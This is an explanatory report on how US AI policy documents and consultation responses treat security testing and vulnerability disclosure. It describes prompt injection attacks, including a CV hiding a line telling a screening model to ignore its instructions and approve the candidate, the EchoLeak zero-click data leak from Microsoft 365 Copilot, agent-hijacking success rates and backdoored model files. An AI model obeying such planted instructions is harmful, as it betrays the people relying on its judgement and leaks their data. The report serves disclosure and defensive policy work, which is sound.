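# Security testing and vulnerability disclosure in national AI action plans: what governments have asked for

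## What security testing and vulnerability disclosure mean

A national AI action plan is a government document that sets goals for AI policy and assigns tasks to public bodies. Governments have used these plans, and related orders, codes and laws, to address security testing and vulnerability disclosure. Security testing means examining an AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, or for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Vulnerability disclosure refers to the rules and customs that determine whom a person should tell after finding a flaw and when the public should be told. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

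Both practices grew up around ordinary software, and officials have borrowed most of the vocabulary from there. It fits AI only in part.

### What testers are looking for

Some tests measure what a model could help an attacker do. Evaluators might give the model a practice network with known vulnerabilities and record how far it gets in breaking in. The results help a government judge how much harm the model could do if misused, which bears on who should have access and how soon. For that reason, officials often want a pre-deployment evaluation, meaning a test before the developer releases the model. A high score does not indicate a defect, because finding vulnerabilities also helps defenders and the developer may have intended the model to do it.

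Testers also look for ways to attack the model itself, usually through red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make a system fail. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, helped analyze one large red-teaming contest and described it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, by planting instructions in material the agents would read. The research paper on the contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports 464 participants, more than 271,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the whole conversation,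 an advantage that many real attackers would lack. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability, so a government cannot judge how resistant a model is from how capable it is.

A plan that calls for "security testing" without saying more could mean testing whether a model is good at hacking or testing whether outsiders can hijack it. The two kinds of testing need different staff and equipment, and the problems they find have different remedies. A developer can restrict access to a model that is good at hacking, or train it to refuse such requests, whereas a model that outsiders can hijack has a flaw to repair.

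### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

The word "vulnerability" also has two meanings. An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system, such as being open to manipulation by hostile text. An AI-found software vulnerability is a weakness that an AI model discovered in ordinary software, such as a browser or a hospital's database. Whoever maintains the software has to fix it, and they may have no dealings with any AI company. The US clearinghouse known as Gold Eagle is for AI-found software vulnerabilities, not for reports of misbehaving chatbots.

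*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It uses "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A law that requires companies to report incidents may therefore let them keep quiet about a serious flaw that no one has yet exploited.

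### An ordinary flaw, from discovery to repair

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time or once a fix exists. It is a compromise between immediate publication, which would help attackers before anyone could defend against them, and permanent secrecy, which would leave users ignorant of the flaw and let suppliers delay a fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

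A flaw in React, an open-source library that many websites run on, went through all of these in late 2025. Lachlan Davidson, a developer, discovered that an attacker with no password could send a specially built web request to a server using certain React components and make it run the attacker's own code. *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (React, 2025) gives the dates. Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through the bug bounty programme of Meta, which created React. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies and other open-source projects to check it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team published the fix and announced the flaw, but held back further technical details until the fix had spread.

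The announcement included a CVE number, CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw one identifier so that suppliers, customers and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. The team also published a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

The team could not control deployment, the last phase, because a published fix protects only those who install it. When the news broke, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that no one had yet observed attacks but that researchers expected them soon. The flaw's entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, shows that on 5 December, two days after publication, the US government added it to its list of flaws under active attack.

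Ordinary repairs can also fall short. On 11 December, *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) disclosed more flaws, including a case the team had missed and then found internally. Still, each flaw was in a specific piece of code that someone could find and fix.

### A hostile-instruction flaw in an AI assistant

Prompt injection is the best-known AI vulnerability. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a language model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements for a job, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line instead of assessing it as part of the CV. David C attributes the weakness to how language models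 work. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in way to separate its owner's instructions from the material it is processing.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. An outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft privately that month, initial repair work followed by April, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May. The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) confirms that Aim withheld the details until then.

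On paper this is a model case of coordinated disclosure, though it took about five months, compared with four days for React. Deploying the fix was even easier than for React because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw also received an ordinary CVE number, and GCVE (2025) lists it as "Ai command injection", in the general category of injection flaws.

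That disclosure went smoothly largely because one company owned the product and could block the specific route through which data escaped. The weakness in the underlying model is harder to handle this way.

An attack on a language model may work only some of the time, because the model can answer differently on each attempt. Flaws in an unpatched server are quicker to validate, since the same request will usually produce the same result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment in which attackers tried to make an agent carry out five harmful or unauthorised tasks. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when they could try each attack 25 times. The agent ran on an Anthropic model from October 2024, so the figures are dated, but it is still true that someone who receives a report and fails to reproduce the attack has not shown that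 the report is wrong.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it excludes flaws that an attacker could exploit by trying repeatedly. If an attack works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

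There may also be no complete patch. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a similar fix, and advises organisations to treat it as a residual risk and limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. By his account, Microsoft's fix could block the attack path that Aim Labs found, but the model would remain susceptible to prompt injection.

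Retesting with the old attack also gives limited assurance. In CAISI's work, the strongest known attack succeeded against the updated Anthropic model 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, then wrote new attacks for that model and raised the success rate to 81%. This complicates the usual agreement to publish a flaw once it is fixed, which assumes that the supplier can at some point say it is fixed.

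Finally, one attack can affect several developers' models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, found that a significant subset of attacks worked across different models with only minimal changes. In the 2026 contest, attacks that had beaten the most robust models succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time. Ordinary software can also have shared flaws, and React's team had to warn hosting companies and other projects, but those parties could all install one fix from one source. Rival AI developers each have to alter their own model. The finder also has to contact each developer, because recipients do not pass reports on by default, according to Longpre and colleagues. The 12 reporting systems in their survey ask for 7 to 53 pieces of information, and only three accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues propose a single form that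 can go to many recipients, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for shared coordination centres.

Specialists disagree about how much of this calls for new rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct from traditional ones, since the result is leaked data whatever technique was used. The Copilot case supports treating the two alike when the flaw is in a finished product, but it gives much less support for doing so when many models share a weakness that no one knows how to remove.

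### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a supplier's public statement of how outsiders may look for flaws and report them. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which includes advice on writing such a policy. The agencies recommend that suppliers state which methods are prohibited, where to send a report, and how long repair and publication should take. They also recommend acknowledging reports promptly, for example within two or three business days, and offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

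The agencies warn against long embargoes, periods in which everyone involved keeps a flaw secret. Attackers may find the flaw independently, and each additional participant makes a leak more likely. Both risks apply to a weakness common to many AI models, because it may take a long time to reduce and many companies need to know about it.

In a bug bounty, the supplier pays people who report flaws that fall within its rules, which can be narrow. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, although the company runs occasional private programmes for some of them. It has a separate Security Bug Bounty for conventional flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors and found that flaws in AI models were less consistently in scope, so the existence of a bounty is little evidence of whether a company wants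 reports of prompt injection.

Researchers can also report flaws to a government coordinator. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency tries to have the finder, the supplier and itself publish at the same time. Some researchers may hesitate to report because the US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. But CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* excludes flaws that arrive through coordinated disclosure from that process.

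### What force the documents have

The same request can be advisory in one document and legally binding in another. An action plan states what a government intends to do. It may direct an agency to test frontier models, but it does not legally bind the companies that build them, and the agency may lack the money or staff to do the testing.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. Agencies must follow it within the powers and budgets that Congress has given them. It can affect companies indirectly, for example through the terms of government contracts. A later president can revoke it.

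A voluntary code binds companies only as far as they choose to sign and follow it. Some codes are more influential than their voluntary status implies, because a regulator may accept compliance with the code as evidence that a company is obeying a law. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds whomever it names, usually with penalties, though it may take effect years after it passes or leave the details to a regulator.

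Vulnerability disclosure policies are recommended in some cases and mandatory in others. CISA and its partners recommend them to software suppliers in general. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal civilian agencies to publish them, but it does not require bug bounties or apply to private firms. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires suppliers operating in the EU to have them.

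Four questions therefore apply to every country's approach: who tests the model (its developer, a government body or an outsider), when they test it and whether that leaves time to delay the release, who learns of a dangerous result or a flaw, and whether the law requires any of this. One answer does not determine the others. A company may have to test its model without having to share the results with anyone, or it may voluntarily give a model to a government laboratory and be free to stop the following year.

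## What companies and researchers asked for in the 2025 US consultation

The Trump administration asked the public for advice on an AI plan in February 2025, just after the president had revoked the main federal policy on testing frontier models. Much of what companies and researchers proposed had a precedent in that policy, or in promises the largest developers had made a few months before that policy was issued.

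### The commitments of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised that their own staff and outside experts would red-team new models before release, looking for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also promised to tell governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Outsiders who reported weaknesses would be rewarded through new bounties, contests or prizes, or through existing bug bounties expanded to cover AI systems. The commitments carried no penalties of their own.

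Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security. The Commerce Department was to define these models precisely. Until then, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

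The developer had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protections against theft of the model and the results of its red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that now includes CAISI, was to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The order did not require companies to give their models to a government laboratory or wait for approval before release.

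Officials could check early whether a model would meet the compute threshold, since a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need. But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model rather than how dangerous it is, so the duty might not cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes better legal and business conditions for security research, concentrated on testing and red teaming in its comments to NIST on the guidelines. HackerOne (2024), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, pointed out that officials were using "AI red teaming" as a general name for several kinds of test. It asked NIST for a technical guide to AI testing and wanted disclosure processes to cover harms unrelated to security, with "bias bounties" for people who find unfair results.

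President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty but didn't change the companies' 2023 promises, because they never depended on the order.

### The request for information

Three days later the president ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 6 February in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as 90 FR 9088. It invited anyone to propose priority actions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Responses were due by 15 March, could be up to 15 pages long, and had to leave out confidential business information because the government might publish them.

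The notice listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to export controls. One was cybersecurity and another was data security, including "security against AI model attacks". It included no question about who should test frontier models or how people should report flaws in them, so respondents interested in those subjects had to raise them unprompted.

Respondents who favoured testing also had to persuade sceptical officials, who had written in the notice that Executive Order 14110 hampered innovation through "burdensome government requirements". They mostly argued for testing on grounds of national security and competition with China. Some were careful about the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST and that later became CAISI.

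Lima-Strong (2025) reported an early count of over 8,000 submissions in late March. NITRD (2025), the federal research coordination office that collected the responses, posted them on 24 April. The final count was 10,068, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. A few responses from developers, security firms and researchers cannot show what most respondents thought, but they contain detailed proposals on testing.

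### Who would test, and whether a company could refuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted the government to get better at testing frontier models, including the companies' own, partly because officials know things that companies do not. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) recommends government evaluations in areas where the state has "unique expertise", such as cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator needs to know a good deal about such weapons to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is classified.

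The companies disagreed about whether cooperation with the government should be compulsory. OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies would get testing facilities on federal agencies' secure premises and a single "front door" to the government. Officials would learn about risks and about capabilities useful to the United States. They would also examine foreign models for back doors, meaning hidden ways for someone else to get in or take control.

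Anthropic (2025) left room for a legal duty. If evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, it wrote, then "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. This would be a duty on developers to run tests, which is different from a duty to let the government run them. Anthropic also thought the government first needed the means to gather and weigh that evidence. It asked the administration to:

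- keep the US AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements it had signed with AI companies;
- have NIST write national security evaluations and a standard protocol for using them, with help from the intelligence and defence agencies;
- secure classified computing facilities for the tests;
- hire a team with both technical and national security knowledge.

Anthropic offered evidence from tests of two models. It found in its own tests that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and then checked this result in voluntary exercises with the US and UK institutes. It also tested R1, a model that its Chinese competitor DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, and found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic conceded that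 R1 had no direct national security-relevant capabilities, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards more than of a dangerous model.

A government can download a model like R1 and test it without asking anyone, but only after release. To test a model before release, it needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to insist. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can prevent that testing by declining.

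Google asked NIST and the Commerce Department to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, write security guidelines, do research on safeguards, and help a private evaluation industry grow. It also said that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models.

Microsoft also commented, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for continued public investment in the science of AI security and safety, arguing that nobody yet knew how best to test advanced capabilities. In 2026 Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, made much the same argument as Google about expertise, saying that testing for national security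 risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments" (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

The most detailed design for a testing body came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes an AI Center of Excellence within NIST. The government could create it by restructuring, moving or replacing the US AI Safety Institute, as long as the work continued. Testing would be voluntary, under agreements that gave agencies early access to models. Agencies with classified knowledge would write classified tests in their own fields, with the National Security Agency covering hacking and the National Nuclear Security Administration covering nuclear and radiological risks. The think tank also wanted NIST to extend its evaluations to deception by models, collusion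 between AI agents and the automation of AI research.

The submission mainly argued that if the government built its evaluation methods before it needed them, it could respond quickly to a real danger and would be less likely to regulate an imaginary one. Anthropic reasoned similarly. Someone who wants mandatory testing soon could object that gathering evidence can go on indefinitely, and neither submission names a result that would trigger a requirement.

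Some academics were more willing to require testing from the start. Hubbard, Wagman and Stanger, writing for a research network based at Harvard, wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute. In *GETTING-Plurality Research Network Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information*, they said that developers should be "encouraged, and in some cases required" to carry out adversarial testing for high-risk uses. They doubted that companies would deal adequately with national security threats and cybercrime voluntarily, and worried that countries would compete by lowering their standards. Their model for preventing that was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. An AI equivalent would have independent evaluations, audits and enforcement.

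IBM (2025), by contrast, asked for a "permissive regulatory regime", arguing that it would bring innovation and prosperity. This is an argument against new burdens in general, but it is compatible with voluntary government testing, which places no burden on companies that decline it.

### What developers wanted in return

OpenAI presented its partnership as an exchange in which the government would receive knowledge and access, and companies would get relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and argued that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies, while states would find it harder to police Chinese competitors. Companies that took part would also get an easier route to federal contracts, strong protection for the information they shared, and liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example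 of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024.

Overriding state law in this way is called pre-emption, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would take an act of Congress. The executive branch could set up the testing partnership alone, but it could not grant the exemption from state law, the most valuable part of the bargain. If Congress granted it, testing would be less optional than it sounds, because a company that stayed out would still be subject to state law. OpenAI did not specify how much testing a company would have to accept to qualify, or what would happen if a test found something dangerous. A company might therefore escape a binding state rule by joining a programme with few requirements.

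Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, but it gave more attention to foreign governments. It objected in particular to those that might demand duplicate testing before a model could enter their markets. It proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a US developer would work with the US government on a narrow, rigorous set of assessments and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. Google summed this up as "test once, run everywhere".

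Repeating the same tests in twenty countries would waste scarce expertise, and each extra copy of an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak. But the UK or South Korea would be relying on tests that Google wanted to keep voluntary, run by the US government, which has an interest in its own companies' exports. A single round of tests by one team may also miss a great deal, as CAISI and British red teamers showed when they wrote new attacks for an updated Anthropic model.

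### Flaws and the people who find them

Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for a system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models, or for legal protection for researchers who look for them, although both companies had promised in 2023 to encourage such reports. OpenAI's closest proposal was about selling to the government. The company suggested that federal agencies approve AI tools faster based on criteria such as a recent third-party penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) "with all findings addressed". This is a sensible check on a cloud service, but a service can pass it and still run a model that follows malicious instructions in its input.

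Google wrote about disclosing information about models, rather than vulnerabilities. It opposed laws that would force developers to publish trade secrets or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. It preferred the model cards and technical reports that developers already publish. Google's concern is about public documents, so it applies much less to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which begins in private.

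HackerOne's submission centred on flaw reporting. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, summarised it in *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*. The company asked for incentives for red teaming of high-risk AI systems, both before deployment and periodically afterwards. It also asked for a standard process for disclosing flaws in AI models and for safe harbours for independent researchers. It wanted the law to encourage companies to share red-team results, and public money for test beds and better tools.

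HackerOne would profit from most of these proposals. Its *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a platform that offers bug bounties, vulnerability disclosure, penetration testing and AI red teaming. The company also supported a flaw bounty at Anthropic. Its financial interest is a good reason to question whether paid red teaming is the best use of a limited security budget. That interest is a weaker reason to doubt the safe harbour, which costs the government little and which CISA, which has no commercial stake, has since recommended to software suppliers.

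The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had no such product, reached similar conclusions. It asked for NIST or another agency to publish voluntary guidance to help companies encourage independent testing for both AI-specific risks and traditional security flaws. The guidance could include disclosure programmes and bug bounties that protect good-faith researchers from liability, with written rules on what they may test, which methods they may use and how they should report their findings.

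The think tank also wanted CISA to adapt the public CVE catalogue of flaws to AI vulnerabilities or develop a separate process for them. It wanted NIST to update its National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries, to sort AI flaws properly. The Copilot flaw fitted the existing records because it was in one company's product. A weakness shared by many developers' models would be harder to enter, since there is no single product to name and perhaps no fixed version to recommend.

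Other academics wanted a firmer safe harbour for good-faith research on safety and trustworthiness. They asked the government to require AI companies to adopt one, and asked the Justice Department to commit to not prosecuting such research. They also favoured rules or incentives for reporting worrying AI behaviour as well as actual incidents, which would close the gap left by laws that cover only incidents. In October, after the consultation had closed, HackerOne (2025) told the White House that the Justice Department's existing policy protected security testing but not tests for problems such as toxic content.

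Protect AI, a start-up that sells security tools for AI, warns in *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a model file can itself carry an attack. Developers often download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, and some file formats allow hidden code to run as soon as a user loads the model. The company reported that its own researchers and others had found thousands of models with such back doors on Hugging Face. It proposed scanning model files routinely, as companies already scan ordinary code, and having developers sign them cryptographically so that users can detect tampering.

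Protect AI also asked for continuous red teaming in finance and defence. It argued that systems for battlefield intelligence or autonomous targeting should undergo adversarial tests before deployment, and that military software should automatically block any model that fails a security check. The Defense Department could impose these strict rules as a customer, without a new law for the whole industry. Protect AI named model scanning and red teaming among its own products. It did not ask for a process through which outsiders could report flaws.

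### Sharing information about attackers

Developers said more about threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking and how. OpenAI wanted the government to give American AI companies classified threat intelligence, including on economic espionage by China. Google wanted more information shared with industry about attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI.

Anthropic proposed classified and unclassified channels for frontier developers and the intelligence agencies to share information in both directions. These would be modelled on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in critical industries exchange warnings. The channels would carry ordinary cyber intelligence and reports of model misuse, especially by foreign actors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested starting with a pilot, similar to programmes that CISA and the Energy Department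 already ran. It also wanted the government to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping to protect it.

Companies liked these channels, probably because they would get intelligence they could not buy and nobody would examine their models. But the channels would do little for an independent researcher who discovers a new form of prompt injection. She probably has no security clearance, and she needs an address to write to and some assurance that the company will not sue her.

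### The requests compared

| Respondent | Government testing | Mandatory or voluntary | Outside red teaming | Flaw reporting | Safe harbour | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, through one "front door" | Voluntary | Penetration test as a criterion for federal approval | No request | No request | Classified threat intelligence for companies |
| Anthropic | Yes, keeping the US AI Safety Institute | Developers must test if evidence shows critical risks | Third-party testing through the US AI Safety Institute | None in its testing and security proposals | None in its testing and security proposals | Two-way channels with intelligence agencies |
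| Google | Yes, with other countries accepting the results | Voluntary | Support for a private evaluation industry | No request | No request | More threat sharing with industry |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Yes, through a NIST centre, with some classified tests | Voluntary | Guidance to encourage it | Adapt CVE and the National Vulnerability Database | Guidance on protecting researchers from liability | Pilot programme and classified briefings |
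| Cohen, for HackerOne | Not in her summary | Incentives | Before and after deployment, for high-risk systems | Standard process | Yes | Legal changes to encourage sharing of red-team results |
| Protect AI | Validation of models for military use | Strict rules for defence systems | Continuous, in finance and defence | No request | No request | No request |
| Hubbard and colleagues | Yes, keeping the US AI Safety Institute | Required in some high-risk cases | Independent evaluations and audits | No request | No request | Regular reporting under global standards |

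Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission, but it still wanted stricter export controls and transparency standards.

Respondents said little about how to handle the flaws that AI models would find in ordinary software, a problem that would soon occupy the government. OpenAI, Google, Protect AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made no proposal for this, though there were already signs that such flaws were coming. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted that researchers had built AI systems able to identify zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the supplier does not yet know about, but it treated this ability as something for the government to measure. Google recommended pilots that would build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a Pentagon contest for AI systems that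 find and repair software flaws, but as a promising line of research. Neither discussed who would check the reports, decide which were urgent and get them to the volunteers and small companies that maintain much of the world's software.

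## America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025, four months after the consultation closed. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each part consists of short policy statements followed by lists of "recommended policy actions", many of which name a lead agency. The items on testing models are in the first and third parts, and those on handling flaws are in the second.

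*White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan as a set of nonbinding policy goals. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. President Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of the plan into effect, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The orders covered data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models that agencies buy, so none of them dealt with the plan's items on security testing.

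### Testing AI models

Under the plan's main testing item, CAISI would evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies would help where they have expertise in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have.

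On that reasoning, testing gives the government early warning without requiring anyone to delay a release. The item does not specify whether CAISI would test before release, which models count as frontier models, or what would follow a bad result. The phrase "in partnership" implies that the developer agrees to the testing. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

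America's AI Action Plan sets firm conditions on other subjects. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Agencies would contract only with language model developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". The plan sets no similar purchasing condition for security testing, although the White House could have set one without Congress.

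CAISI would also lead evaluations of adversaries' AI systems that American businesses and critical infrastructure use. Working with national security agencies, it would look for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and back doors, and compare the capabilities of American and foreign systems. It could test a foreign model without partnering with the developer if the developer has published the model for download. Under a separate item, CAISI would study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Testers can check for this by asking political questions, but a back door is much harder to find because it may respond only to a trigger that the testers don't know.

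To do this, CAISI and several other agencies would recruit leading AI researchers and keep a set of national security evaluations up to date. The plan gives no budget or staff numbers for the work.

The plan proposes a hackathon, which is the closest it comes to inviting outsiders to look for flaws. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners would recruit leading academics from American institutions to look for security weaknesses in AI systems. The recruits would also check how transparent and effective the systems are, along with what the plan calls "use control". Researchers without a university post would apparently not qualify, and the item leaves open who would receive the findings and whether participants could publish them.

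The plan also calls for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, to lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out why a model produced a particular output), control of AI systems, and adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands hostile input). Prompt injection is a failure of adversarial robustness. If it has no complete fix today, this research could eventually do more to prevent it than any system for reporting individual cases.

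The plan also covers testing methods. NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would pay for test beds. The White House added that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could lead to binding tests in some industries. A medical device regulator, for example, might come to expect test results for devices that use AI, though the duty would probably fall on the device manufacturer rather than the company that built the model.

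### Handling flaws in AI systems

The plan's vulnerability items are about AI vulnerabilities. The White House observed that AI's improving coding ability would help both attackers and defenders, and it encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to use AI defensive tools. But it recommended nothing on how to check, rank and repair the software flaws those tools would find. The government addressed this in 2026 with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes.

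Homeland Security would lead the largest new project, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. The centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. Existing centres each serve one sector, such as water, finance or healthcare, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, noted that this would be the first for a specific technology. This could be useful because a bank and a hospital may use the same AI model and need the same warning. But it also makes membership harder to define, since almost any large organisation could claim a place.

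Homeland Security would also issue guidance to private companies on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Another item calls for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", through existing channels for sharing cyber vulnerabilities. This item names no lead agency, and "as appropriate" gives agencies broad discretion to withhold vulnerabilities.

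CISA publishes two playbooks for federal civilian agencies, one for responding to security incidents and one for vulnerabilities. The White House wanted both to address AI systems, and to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. An incident team used to conventional break-ins may need that advice, because if an AI assistant leaks data after following a hidden instruction in an email, there may be no malicious program to remove or stolen password to reset.

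NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, such as the portable kits they take to a victim's site.

### The clause in Executive Order 14306

The plan's last item on vulnerabilities asks the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to encourage "responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" as they implement Executive Order 14306. President Trump signed that cybersecurity order on 6 June 2025, and unlike the plan, it binds agencies.

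Its AI clause gave the heads of those three bodies until 1 November 2025 to include AI software vulnerabilities and compromises in their existing systems for managing vulnerabilities. They had to cover AI when tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and to share indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are signs of a possible break-in, such as a suspicious file or network address.

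So if a Pentagon office found that outsiders could hijack one of its AI agents, the office should record and follow up that flaw as it would a flaw in a web server. This prevents AI flaws from being neglected because neither the security staff nor the AI staff takes responsibility for them. But the ordinary process suits some AI flaws better than others. A model file with hidden malicious code leaves a trace that other agencies can search for. A hostile instruction, though, may be an ordinary sentence that the attacker rewords every time, so sharing one example may not help another agency recognise the attack.

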